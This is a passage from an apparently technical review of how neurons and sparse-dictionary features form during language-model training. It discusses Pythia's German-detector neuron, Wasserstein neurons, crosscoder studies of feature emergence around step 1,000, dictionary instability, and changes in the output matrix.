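The indirect effect is harder to explain. Quirke and colleagues studied it with 189 German trigrams, sequences of three tokens in which the model has to predict the third. They put 20 randomly chosen common German tokens before each trigram so that the model couldn't rely on a meaningful sentence.

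The model learned nearly all the trigrams at around step 512, and its loss on them improved only slightly afterwards. At that stage, ablating L3N669 had almost no effect on this loss. The model's dependence on the neuron became noticeable only after about step 20,000 and then grew gradually. By the end of training, ablating it more than doubled the loss.

In the finished model, neurons in later layers promote the third token when two conditions hold: the first two tokens are present and L3N669 is active. A single neuron could combine the conditions as follows. Let r be the later neuron's input weights, c the output weights of L3N669, and a its activation. Ignoring normalisation, the later neuron's pre-activation is

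z = r · (everything else) + a (r · c) + constant

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the right two tokens contribute 2, an active German neuron contributes 3, and the constant is −3. With the two tokens alone, z is −1 and the activation is −0.16 after GELU. With the German neuron alone, z is 0 and so is the activation. With both, z is 2 and the activation is 1.95. The actual mechanism is more complicated because each trigram involves several later neurons, each of which also takes part in other sequences.

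Quirke and colleagues call this a second-order circuit, meaning one that connects existing parts. Language detection and trigram prediction both formed early and independently, and the connection between them developed over tens of thousands of steps. Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that every ability consists of small pieces that each appear suddenly. This circuit fits that hypothesis poorly, though Quirke and colleagues don't claim to have refuted it. The abilities themselves appeared quickly, and only the way the model produces them changed slowly.

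The connection's formation is surprising because the model could already predict the trigrams. The researchers suspect that it reduces interference. The model stores many sequences in the same few neurons, so unrelated text may partly activate a German trigram, and requiring the text to be German would prevent this. If so, the connection should lower the loss on English or other text that contains similar fragments, but not on the German trigrams. Measuring the loss on such fragments at successive checkpoints would test this.

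The researchers chose these trigrams because they depend strongly on L3N669, and don't claim that German trigrams in general do. If they chose them using the finished model, this could also exaggerate the growth, since trigrams selected for a strong effect at the end of training will tend to show a weaker one earlier. The result for ordinary German text doesn't have this problem, and the ablation effect grew enormously there too. The evidence for gradual growth is therefore convincing for this neuron, but it comes from a single run of one of the smallest Pythia models.

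### Neurons that separate similar inputs

Kong and colleagues selected neurons without first choosing a contrast. They ran WikiText 2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, through the model and looked for neurons whose pre-activations don't follow a bell curve. They call these Wasserstein neurons, after the measure they used. To calculate it, one rescales the N pre-activations to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and sorts them. In its usual form, the Wasserstein distance (WD) from a bell curve is then

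WD = (1/N) Σ |z_(k) − q_k|

where z_(k) is the k-th smallest pre-activation and q_k is the value one would expect in that position if the distribution were exactly normal. A perfect bell curve has a WD of 0. If a neuron's pre-activation took only two values, equally often, its WD would be about 0.54.

A high WD suggests that the neuron sorts its inputs into groups, but not whether those inputs were very different to begin with. Mapping difficulty (MD) addresses this. Kong and colleagues took random pairs of input vectors x_i and x_j, with pre-activations z_i and z_j, and calculated

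MD = average of (|z_i − z_j| / D_z) / (‖x_i − x_j‖ / D_x)

Here D_z is the median difference in pre-activation among the pairs, and D_x is the largest distance between two inputs. A pair of inputs that are 0.2 D_x apart and whose pre-activations differ by 3 D_z contributes 3 / 0.2 = 15 to the average. A pair that are 0.6 D_x apart and whose pre-activations differ by D_z contributes 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.7.

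WD and MD select mostly the same neurons. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the 1% of neurons with the highest WD and the 1% with the highest MD shared 80% to 91% of their members. The overlap was much smaller when the researchers ranked neurons by how lopsided their distribution was or how heavy its tails were. WD is therefore a reasonable substitute for MD and is easier to calculate.

One example is neuron 5176 in the second MLP block of Pythia-1.4B. Among 1,000 random token pairs, the ten that it separated most relative to their distance consisted mainly of function words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten, both pre-activations were negative. GELU doesn't erase such differences, since its output is almost zero for a strongly negative pre-activation but not for a mildly negative one.

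Other neurons in the same block also had recognisable specialities. One separated "and" from many other tokens, another separated past-tense verbs, and others picked out punctuation or numbers. For each neuron, Kong and colleagues compared how often each part of speech appeared in the 50 most separated pairs and in the whole text. The relevant parts of speech were strongly overrepresented in the pairs. These are hand-picked examples from a finished model, so they don't show how many Wasserstein neurons have such a clear speciality.

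### Wasserstein neurons during Pythia's training

To see when these neurons form, Kong and colleagues studied Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. In the second MLP block of each model, they picked the 1% of neurons with the highest WD at the end of training, then measured the same neurons at earlier checkpoints. WD rose sharply within the first 25,000 steps, a sixth of the run, and by then the neurons with the highest values already stood out.

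The input weights of these neurons followed a similar course. The researchers calculated 1 − cos(r_t, r_(t+10,000)), which measures how much a neuron's input weights change direction over 10,000 steps, and divided it by the layer's average. Dividing by the average removes changes that affect the whole layer, such as those due to the falling learning rate. The Wasserstein neurons' weights changed direction more than average early on and less later, so they settled sooner than those of other neurons in the layer.

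However, comparing weights 10,000 steps apart can't show what happened during warm-up. Kong and colleagues also followed only the neurons that had a high WD in the finished model, so they would have missed any that had one early and then lost it. Their finding that neurons specialise early and stay specialised applies only to the neurons they followed. Quirke and colleagues included every neuron that was ever a good German detector and found that most were temporary.

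Accuracy on Targeted Syntactic Evaluation (TSE), a test with about 350,000 minimal pairs, rose with WD, and the two correlated strongly across checkpoints. This correlation alone is weak evidence, because almost any two quantities that increase during training will correlate. Kong and colleagues accept that it doesn't show whether the neurons matter for grammar in particular.

They also tracked which pairs of inputs the neurons separated most, using the 5% of neurons with the highest MD in an early layer of Pythia-1.4B. At the start of training, nearly all these pairs had one positive and one negative pre-activation. This is expected of a random neuron with pre-activations centred on zero, since its most different values lie on opposite sides of zero. As training continued, pairs with two negative values quickly became common, while pairs with two positive values remained rare.

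In the most informative experiment, Kong and colleagues clamped the same 5% of Wasserstein neurons in Pythia-1.4B at each checkpoint, setting negative pre-activations to zero and leaving positive ones unchanged. Clamping caused increasingly many additional errors on BLiMP and TSE as the neurons' average WD rose. They also clamped randomly chosen neurons, and a larger group of low-WD neurons whose clamping did equal harm to the model's overall prediction of text. The number of additional grammatical errors did not clearly follow the rise in WD in either case.

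The model's grammar thus came to depend more on these neurons as they developed, but two effects could exaggerate the measured increase. Early in training, the model already gets many minimal pairs wrong, so an ablation can't lower its accuracy as much. The comparison groups don't fully rule this out, because an ablation that never harms grammar much will show no trend with or without this effect. Clamping a neuron also becomes a bigger change if more of what it encodes moves into its negative range.

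Pythia-1B was already more than 90% accurate on subject–verb agreement at step 2,000. If much of the rise in WD in Pythia-1.4B came after that step, the neurons may have taken over a task the model could already do by other means, much as L3N669 became necessary for trigrams the model could already predict. Measuring WD and grammar at the checkpoints before step 5,000 would help show whether this happened.

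### The same ablation in finished models

The best evidence that Wasserstein neurons matter for grammar in particular comes from the ablations mentioned earlier, in three fully trained models. The table gives the scores after clamping the top 1% of neurons by WD ("Wasserstein") and after clamping enough low-WD neurons to harm overall prediction equally ("Matched"). "General" is the average score on eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading, calculated from the separate results.

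| Model | Test | Unaltered | Wasserstein | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 |
| | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 |
| | General | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 |
| | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 |
| | General | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
| | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 |
| | General | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 |

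Clamping a random 1% of neurons changed these scores by at most 0.3 points. In Llama and Mistral, clamping the Wasserstein neurons reduced TSE accuracy almost to the 50% expected from guessing, while the matched ablation slightly improved it. The matched ablation hurt performance on the general tests far more than clamping the Wasserstein neurons did.

The damage was much smaller on BLiMP, which covers a wider range of grammar. TSE tests only subject–verb agreement, reflexive pronouns such as "himself", and words such as "ever" that need a suitable context, usually a negative one. The neurons therefore seem crucial for certain dependencies between words, but not for grammar as a whole. The result is also weaker in Qwen, where grammar scores fell by only 2 to 6 points and the two ablations did about the same damage on the general tests.

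In Llama, the extra prediction errors fell mainly on determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles, rather than nouns, main verbs or adjectives. Ablating only the first four layers raised the error rate on words like "ever" by 20 points. Later layers mattered less, although damage accumulated as the researchers clamped more of them.

In another experiment, Kong and colleagues tested whether the neurons' negative outputs carry information or merely need to have a certain size. They reversed the sign of these outputs in 2% of Llama's neurons while keeping their size the same. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rose from 6.5 to 2,277, more than it did when all positive values in the same neurons were set to zero. The sign clearly matters, but the size of the increase doesn't measure how much the model normally depends on these outputs, because reversing the sign gives later layers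 values that did not occur in training.

The study includes no training checkpoints for these models, so it can't show when their Wasserstein neurons formed. Kong and colleagues also didn't run the general tests across Pythia's checkpoints. The evidence that the neurons' role in grammar grows during training comes from Pythia, while the clearest evidence that this role is specific to grammar comes from Llama and Mistral.

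### A "work" unit that spread through the layers

Single units are easier to follow in a model designed for it. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025, *TopK Language Models*) trained models that keep only the 64 largest entries of the hidden state in most layers and set the rest to zero. They call these entries neurons, although the entries belong to the hidden state and not to an MLP block. Since each layer adds its output to the same entries, a unit keeps the same index across layers as well as across checkpoints.

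Takahashi and colleagues traced entry 894, which responds to the word "work", in a 24-layer model. It responded selectively only in the lower layers until about step 1,000 of 20,000, and later in nearly all layers. When they increased the entry's value at layer 22 in the finished model and asked it to continue "Once upon a time", the model wrote a story about a power plant and engines.

This single example shows a response spreading through a model, but the model's design may have influenced it. The researchers introduced the 64-entry limit gradually over the first 4,000 steps, so the response spread while they were still changing the model's structure. The limit also made the model worse. On a test of easy science questions, the version with 2,048 entries scored 33%, compared with 64% for an ordinary model of the same depth and width. Pythia may therefore behave differently.

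### From one language to several

A neuron can also keep its subject and lose its tie to one language. Riemenschneider and Frank looked for neurons in BLOOM-560M that respond to any of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake" or "joy". For each concept, they collected English sentences that contain it and 1,000 that don't, and translated them all by machine. They then ranked the sentences by a neuron's highest activation in each and calculated its average precision:

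AP = Σ (R_k − R_(k−1)) P_k

P_k is the share of the top k sentences that contain the concept, and R_k is the share of all sentences with the concept that are among those k. A neuron that ranks every sentence with the concept above every sentence without it scores 1.

Riemenschneider and Frank took the 500 highest-scoring neurons for each concept in each language. Late in training, any two languages shared about a sixth of these neurons, or roughly 80. BLOOM-560M has on the order of 100,000 MLP neurons, so two random sets of 500 would share two or three. At step 1,000, the overlap between languages was much smaller than it was late in training.

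The layers containing the high-scoring neurons also changed during training. At step 0, when the weights were random, the first layer had the most, because a concept usually comes with particular words and even random weights respond differently to different tokens. Training up to step 1,000 strengthened this pattern. By step 100,000, many of the high-scoring neurons were in the middle layers, where the overlap between languages became large. Names and other words that stay the same in translation could make neurons look shared when they aren't, but this would probably happen mainly in the early layers, where the overlap stayed low.

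An intervention supports this account. The researchers used only Spanish sentences to choose the 500 best neurons for a concept, fixed each at its typical value for that concept, and let the model write with no prompt. At step 1,000, the model produced mostly punctuation. At step 10,000, fixing the "earthquake" neurons made it write mainly Spanish text about earthquakes. By step 400,000, the text was still about earthquakes but mostly in English.

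English is the most common language in BLOOM's training data, so the model may simply write English by default. If so, the neurons have stopped making the model write Spanish but have not necessarily become English neurons. Neurons chosen with Swahili sentences never produced Swahili at any checkpoint. The experiment therefore can't show a shift from language-specific to shared neurons for languages that are rare in the training data.

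## Features tracked across checkpoints with sparse dictionaries

Following a single neuron through training works well only while a pattern stays in that neuron. In the earlier example of two units that swap roles, the layer separates German from English just as well after the swap, but along a different direction in activation space. This may be why some of the German detectors in Pythia-70M faded, and measuring neurons one at a time can't rule it out.

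Ge et al. and Bayazit et al. therefore looked instead for directions in the hidden state after a middle layer. These directions, or features, don't correspond to particular neurons, so the results complement the neuron studies but can't directly confirm them.

### One code, with a decoder for each checkpoint

To fit a crosscoder, researchers run the same text through several checkpoints and collect the hidden states. Let a^θ be the hidden state for some token at checkpoint θ. The crosscoder combines the hidden states from all checkpoints into one code, a list with one number per feature:

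f = σ( Σ_θ E^θ a^θ + b )

E^θ is the encoder matrix for checkpoint θ, b is a constant vector, and σ sets weak values to zero. Each checkpoint also has its own decoder, which approximates that checkpoint's hidden state from the shared code:

â^θ = b^θ + f_1 d_1^θ + f_2 d_2^θ + … + f_m d_m^θ

Feature i therefore has a single strength, f_i, on each token, but its direction, d_i^θ, can change from one checkpoint to the next. Fitting the crosscoder minimises

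loss = Σ_θ ‖a^θ − â^θ‖² + λ Σ_θ Σ_i Ω( f_i ‖d_i^θ‖ )

The first sum is the approximation error. The second is the penalty for using features, where λ sets its weight and Ω is an increasing function. The penalty includes the length of the decoder vector because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making every strength tiny and every decoder vector huge.

The length ‖d_i^θ‖, called the decoder norm, indicates how strongly feature i is present at checkpoint θ. To see why, suppose the penalty is L1, the simplest choice, with Ω(u) = u, and a feature accounts for a component of length c in the hidden state at one checkpoint. If the crosscoder reproduces a length s of that component, the resulting loss is (c − s)² + λs. This is smallest at s = c − λ/2, or at s = 0 if c is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the crosscoder reproduces a length of 2.8 from a component of length 3. If the feature is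 absent, c is 0, so s is also 0 and the decoder norm shrinks to zero.

However, a component of length 0.15 also gives 0, so a feature that is strong at one checkpoint and weak at another can look as if it existed at only one. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which uses crosscoders to compare models, avoids the L1 penalty because of such artefacts. Bayazit and colleagues used L1. Ge and colleagues used a penalty that levels off for strong activations. This should distort strong features less, but the penalty is still nearly linear for weak activations.

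Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to layer 6 of Pythia-160M and layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B, using all 20 checkpoints before step 10,000 and 12 later ones. Because every checkpoint needs its own encoder and decoder, their largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M has about 4.8 billion weights, thirty times as many as the model. The crosscoders seem to lose little by covering so many checkpoints at once. They approximated each checkpoint about as well as sparse autoencoders, the usual kind of sparse dictionary, which fit only one checkpoint each, and they used about as many active features. In contrast, a dictionary that He and colleagues fitted only to the readout weights of Pythia-160M's final checkpoint failed on early checkpoints.

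### Testing the decoder norm

Ge and colleagues tested whether the decoder norm measures a feature's presence. For each feature in a small crosscoder (6,144 features) and each checkpoint, they trained a probe to predict from that checkpoint's hidden state whether the feature was active. The probe's error should be low if the feature is present. The error and the decoder norm had an average correlation of −0.87 across checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between features.

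This is good evidence that the norm shows how easily a feature can be read from the hidden state. But the probe's labels came from the crosscoder itself, so the test can't show that the feature is a natural unit of the model or that the model uses it.

Bayazit and colleagues compared features' decoder norms with the effects of ablating them. For each of four kinds of subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B, they took the ten features that mattered most and ablated them one by one at two checkpoints. They checked whether features with a larger share of their norm at the later checkpoint also had a larger share of their effect there. Between 128 million and 1 billion tokens (steps 64 and 512), the rank correlation averaged 0.71 but was only 0.32 for one kind of agreement. Between 1 and 4 billion tokens, it averaged 0.87. In the earliest stage of training, decoder norms are thus a poorer guide to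 which features the model uses.

### What forms around step 1,000

In both Pythia models, most features followed one of two patterns. Initialisation features were present in the random network, dropped suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly decayed. Emergent features mostly began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later times. Some rose abruptly and others gradually. In the first two layers of Pythia-160M, most features were present from the start.

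Ge and colleagues counted a feature as present at any checkpoint where its norm exceeded 0.3. Most emergent features were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. Because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000, a feature that appears at step 1,000 and lasts to the end is present at only 66% of them, and one that appears at step 3,000 is present at only 59%. So most emergent features had formed by about step 2,000 and lasted for nearly all of the remaining run.

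The two patterns also appeared in two Pythia-160M runs with other random seeds, with a different text collection, and with half as many checkpoints. A GPT-2 model showed the same transition, but its initialisation features reached their highest norms somewhat later. Ge and colleagues attribute this delay to the large vectors GPT-2 adds at the start to mark each token's position. They had rescaled the hidden states of every checkpoint to the same average length, so large position vectors made the rest of the hidden state smaller after rescaling. A decoder norm can therefore rise or fall because other parts of the hidden state have changed.

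Ge and colleagues also report that, for most features, the direction before step 1,000 was almost at right angles to the direction after it. The directions then turned more slowly, and the final ones still clearly resembled those just after step 1,000.

The sharp turn may mostly mark the appearance of new features rather than the rotation of existing ones, because the averages include emergent features. Before step 1,000, these features have very short decoder vectors, whose directions may be largely accidental and so almost at right angles to the later ones. Initialisation features would test rotation better, since they have substantial vectors both before and after step 1,000.

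### How much room the features take up

Ge and colleagues also measured how crowded the features are. The dimensionality of feature i at one checkpoint is

D_i = ‖d_i‖² / Σ_j (u_i · d_j)²

where u_i is d_i rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. Take vectors of length 1 in a plane. If there are two at right angles, each has a dimensionality of 1, so the total is 2. Three vectors spaced 120 degrees apart have 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.67 each, and the total is still 2. But if all three pointed the same way, each would have one third and the total would be 1. Features that spread out evenly use all the available dimensions, while crowded features use fewer.

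In both models, the total dimensionality fell and then rose around step 1,000. In Pythia-160M it eventually reached about 70% of the hidden state's 768 dimensions. The share was lower in Pythia-6.9B, probably because its crosscoder had fewer features for a much larger hidden state, so the level depends partly on the dictionary. Ge and colleagues suggest that the initialisation features become compressed to make room for emergent ones. This is plausible, but massive activations could also explain the fall, because they appear around step 1,000 too and compress the middle layers' hidden states along one direction. The total dimensionality is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

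### From the previous word to the wider context

To find out what forms when, Ge and colleagues searched the Pythia-6.9B crosscoder for three well-studied types of feature, using fixed rules:

| Type | Responds to | Typical time of formation |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Many different tokens, provided they follow a particular one | Steps 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Induction | The second A in a sequence A B … A B, helping to predict B | Mostly steps 10,000 to 100,000 |
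| Context-sensitive | Long stretches of a particular kind of text | Mostly steps 10,000 to 100,000 |

This order makes sense for the first two types. To predict B, the model has to find a token that followed an earlier A, so it needs information about previous tokens first.

More complex features tend to peak later in training, but the link is weak. Ge and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). The ratings had a correlation of 0.309 with the time of each feature's peak. This is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002), but it accounts for only about 10% of the variation, and there are many exceptions in both directions.

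Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, had found a similar order with a different method. They fitted a chain of sparse autoencoders to successive checkpoints of Pythia-410M, starting each one from the weights of the one before. Features for single tokens, such as "century", were present from the beginning, while features for concepts, such as user authentication, developed gradually. For each feature, they took the 25 tokens in context that activated it most at the end of training and calculated

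progress = average similarity of their hidden states − average similarity of random hidden states

For most features, progress rose smoothly. However, the 25 examples were chosen at the final checkpoint, so the analysis could not have detected features that formed early and then disappeared.

### "The teachers near the desk are"

Ge and colleagues then asked which features help Pythia-160M with agreement across a distracting phrase. They compared sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are" with versions in which the subject had the other number. Let m be the score of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. They estimated each feature's contribution as

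attribution_i = [f_i(original) − f_i(altered)] × ∂m/∂f_i

with the slope averaged over ten points between the two sentences. If changing "teachers" to "teacher" lowers a feature's strength from 2 to 0, and each unit of strength raises m by 0.3, the attribution is 0.6.

The first two features to appear were for plural nouns, and one of them was specialised for plural subjects. A feature for compound subjects and phrases such as "near the desk" appeared later, as did two features that mark where such a phrase ends. The largest contributor alternated among these three later features. This order is reasonable, since marking the end of the phrase is useful only if the number of the subject is available.

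Removing a few dozen of the top features disrupted agreement, and keeping only those features largely restored it. Random features had far less effect. These results are stronger evidence that the features matter than their labels alone.

Cases where one feature disappears as another appears are harder to interpret, because Ge and colleagues found that a crosscoder sometimes splits one concept into several features that exist at different times. Three features responded to long repeated passages, each in a different period of training. In larger dictionaries the concept split into more features, although almost exactly one was active at each checkpoint after step 2,000. The two features for the end of a phrase, one more accurate than the other, could be a similar case. If so, the model refined one detector rather than replacing it. Ge and colleagues describe such splits as rare and mostly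 limited to features that are active very often.

### Which features matter at each stage

Bayazit and colleagues fitted smaller crosscoders, with 16,384 features, to two or three checkpoints at a time. For Pythia-1B, their main set of three consists of 1 billion tokens (step 512), 4 billion (step 2,000) and the end of training, which they count as 286 billion. They then measured each feature's indirect effect on agreement. This starts from the model's preference for the wrong verb,

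m = ln P(wrong) − ln P(right)

and the indirect effect, IE, is m with the feature set to zero minus m in the normal run. A positive value means that the feature helps. To avoid thousands of separate ablations, they estimated it from gradients, much as Ge and colleagues did.

Suppose that at 4 billion tokens the model normally gives "are" a probability of 0.30 and "is" 0.10, so m is −1.10. Without the feature, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.15, and m is −0.29. The indirect effect is 0.81. The relative indirect effect compares this value with those at the other checkpoints:

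RelIE_c = |IE_c| / (|IE_1| + |IE_2| + |IE_3|)

If the indirect effects at the three checkpoints are 0.20, 0.81 and 0.61, dividing each by their sum of 1.62 gives relative effects of 0.12, 0.50 and 0.38, so half of the feature's total effect falls at 4 billion tokens. Relative effects predicted the results of actual ablations better than decoder norms did, with an average rank correlation of 0.95 versus 0.79 in Pythia-1B. However, they don't show the size or sign of the effect. A feature that harms agreement early and helps it equally later would have equal relative effects at both points.

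The table shows some of the features that were most important for agreement at one or more of the checkpoints.

| Feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
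| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Line breaks | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.82 |

Features for word pieces and single words mattered most early in training, and features for grammatical classes became more important later. Many of the changes in how the model handled agreement came after 4 billion tokens, when its accuracy had already levelled off. OLMo-1B showed a similar shift over a longer period.

The shift is incomplete, as the line-break feature shows. The labels are subjective. Bayazit and colleagues wrote them from the texts that activated each feature most, though without seeing the relative effects, and could not interpret some features. The crosscoder also approximates the hidden state less well at the end of training. Replacing the hidden state with this approximation raised the loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens but by 0.54 at 286 billion, so the table may omit important late features.

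In BLOOM-1B, the multilingual model, languages came to share more features during training. At 6 billion tokens, one feature detected main verbs only in English. By 341 billion tokens, the top ten features for number agreement overlapped much more between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Hindi shared fewer features with these languages, and most of those responded to punctuation or brackets. This agrees with what Riemenschneider and Frank found for neurons in the smaller BLOOM model.

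### Interpretable features in random networks

A feature can respond to a recognisable pattern without being a product of training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and to versions of the same models with random weights, including the checkpoints at step 0. A language model wrote an explanation of each sampled feature from texts that activated it, then used only this explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in other texts were the ones that activated the feature.

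In the larger models, features from random networks scored almost as well as those from trained ones, but the gap was wider in the smallest model. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector with a new random one at every occurrence, and scores fell nearly to chance. Random layers therefore seem to preserve much of the differences between tokens' vectors, which a dictionary can find.

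The features themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ p_v ln p_v

where p_v is token v's share of the feature's total activation in its top examples. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on four has 1.39. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In random ones it stayed low, which means that their features responded to one token or a few.

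This fits the initialisation features that Ge and colleagues describe. Their crosscoders include step 0, so they can separate features present at initialisation from those that formed during training. The earliest Pythia checkpoint that Bayazit and colleagues used is step 64. A detector for "-ans" that matters at step 512 may have existed before training began, and training may only have connected it to the choice of verb.

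### Different dictionaries from the same model

The features a dictionary learns also depend on its random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, fitted two dictionaries of 32,768 features to the same MLP block in Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They paired features across the dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the encoder vectors and between the decoder vectors. Only 42% of the features were shared. Among nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Two runs of a larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features.

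Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so a clear label doesn't show that a feature would appear again. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) gives a similar warning, using crosscoders to follow a network as it learns one task after another.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that unstable features usually have little effect on their own and mostly respond to rare surface patterns. Together, however, they reflect small groups of dimensions that recur across dictionaries, though each dictionary divides them up differently.

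Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found an exception. In several models, including Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, the features with the largest ablation effects were the least likely to recur. They trace this to the dominant direction that massive activations create. For example, a dictionary can reproduce the vector (10, 0) with one feature in the direction (1, 0) at strength 10, or with a pair of features in the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) at strength 8.33 each. The second components of the pair cancel. Ablating either feature in the pair therefore leaves an error of 6.67 in an unrelated direction, so each looks extremely important.

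The L1 penalty discourages this solution because the strengths add up to 16.7 instead of 10. In the three Pythia models for which Delisle and Tan compared penalties, at least 96% of the 50 most important features recurred with L1, compared with 9% to 10% with TopK, which limits only the number of active features. When they removed the dominant direction before fitting crosscoders to pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, the share that recurred rose from 3–4% to 83–93%.

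This correction also helped with subject–verb agreement. They changed the activations of five of the top 50 features in Pythia-1.4B to try to reverse the model's preference between "is" and "are". To count as a success, the change had to reverse the preference when it came from a different subject, but not when it came from a different distracting noun. This never succeeded with the original ranking, but it succeeded 32% of the time after they excluded the features that lay partly along the dominant direction.

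Bayazit and colleagues used an L1 penalty, so this problem probably affects them little. The penalty that Ge and colleagues used falls between the types that Delisle and Tan tested, and nobody has tested their crosscoders for the problem. Ge and colleagues repeated their experiments with different seeds for the language model, but not for the crosscoder. The timing was similar across models, which makes the general pattern fairly secure, but claims about single features are less secure. Bayazit and colleagues fit crosscoders with three seeds, and all reconstructed the hidden states well, but this doesn't show that they learned the same features each time.

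### Does anything form before step 1,000?

Ge and colleagues conclude that few features form before step 1,000, while Bayazit and colleagues found features that affect subject-verb agreement at step 512. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the groups measured different things. A decoder norm shows whether a feature can be read from the hidden state, while an indirect effect shows whether the model's prediction depends on it. A single-word detector can be present from step 0 and start to influence the model's choice of verb by step 512 without counting as emergent. The poor match between norms and ablation effects in this period fits this explanation.

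In the crosscoder for the checkpoints at 1 and 4 billion tokens, one feature responded to regular plural nouns for groups of people and promoted plural verbs. It had a measured effect only at 1 billion tokens. By 4 billion tokens, other features for plural nouns served a similar function. Such a feature is more general than a word-piece detector, and random weights are unlikely to produce it.

Ge and colleagues could easily have missed features like this. Their overview plots show 50 random features each. If 1% of the 98,304 features in the largest crosscoder, nearly a thousand, had formed before step 1,000, a sample of 50 would still have about a 60% chance of containing none of them. A feature that exists only at steps 256 and 512 also improves the approximation at just 2 of 32 checkpoints, so including it improves the crosscoder's overall fit very little. By contrast, step 512 is one of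 only three checkpoints in the set that Bayazit and colleagues used. Ge and colleagues also ranked features for agreement by their average attribution over all 32 checkpoints, which favours features that last.

Their claim therefore holds for most lasting features in the middle layers of the models they studied. It doesn't rule out a smaller number of temporary features, like the German detectors that worked best around step 512 in Pythia-70M. Fitting a crosscoder only to the checkpoints from step 0 to 2,000, and measuring indirect effects at each, would show how many such features there are.

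## How the output matrix learns words and delays what the model shows

A neuron or feature can change a model's choice between "is" and "are" only through the output matrix. Since this matrix starts random, the hidden state may contain information before the token scores reflect it. He et al. looked for this delay in three Pythia models, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, and four small models they trained themselves.

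### Splitting a change in a token's score

The score of token v is h · w_v. Suppose training changes the hidden state for some prompt by Δh and the token's readout row by Δw_v. The score then changes by

Δs_v = Δh · w_v + h · Δw_v + Δh · Δw_v

The hidden-state term, Δh · w_v, is the change if the readout had stayed the same, and the readout term, h · Δw_v, is the change if the hidden state had stayed the same. The joint term, Δh · Δw_v, can be nonzero only if both changed.

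In the following invented example, the hidden state has two entries. One is always 1, and the other is positive after a plural subject and negative after a singular one.

| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, plural subject | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Hidden state, singular subject | (1, −1) | (1, −2) |
| Readout row for "are" | (0.2, 0) | (0.2, 0.3) |
| Readout row for "is" | (0.3, 0) | (0.3, −0.3) |
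| Scores after a plural subject | are 0.2, is 0.3 | are 0.8, is −0.3 |
| Scores after a singular subject | are 0.2, is 0.3 | are −0.4, is 0.9 |

A probe on the early hidden states would get every case right, because their second entry separates the cases. But both readout rows have a zero in that position, so the model always gives "is" the higher score and is right only half the time.

After a plural subject, the score of "are" later rises by 0.6. The hidden-state term is 0, because the old row has a weight of 0 on the entry that changed, and the readout and joint terms are 0.3 each. The hidden state separated plural subjects from the start, but anyone who looked only at the outputs would conclude that the model had just learned to recognise them.

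Combining the early hidden states with the later readout rows would already favor the right verb. After a plural subject, "are" would score 0.5 and "is" would score 0, while after a singular one they would score −0.1 and 0.6. He and colleagues call this a readout swap, and they found a real case in Pythia-1B at step 1,000. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model scored "is" above "are", but applying the readout from the end of training to the same hidden state scored "are" higher.

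One paper calls information "available" if a linear probe can read it from the last hidden state, and "natively expressed" if the model's own readout scores the right answer above the alternatives.

### When the readout changes most

To follow the readout through training, He and colleagues adapted the crosscoder that Ge and colleagues had fitted to hidden states. Their crosscoders take readout rows as input, so they need the model's weights but no text. Each one approximates every token's row at 32 checkpoints, using an average of 1% to 2% of its features per row. The crosscoders accounted for 81% to 92% of the variation in the rows.

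They then looked for a period in which several kinds of change coincide. Six measures describe the change from one checkpoint to the next, including how much the features' decoder norms change, how far their directions turn, and how much the set of strongest features changes. After rescaling each measure to run from 0 to 1, they combined them into a reorganisation score for each stretch of training:

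score = (m_1 m_2 m_3 m_4 m_5 m_6)^(1/6)

A stretch's score is the product of the six measures, so it is high only if all six are fairly high and zero if any one is zero.

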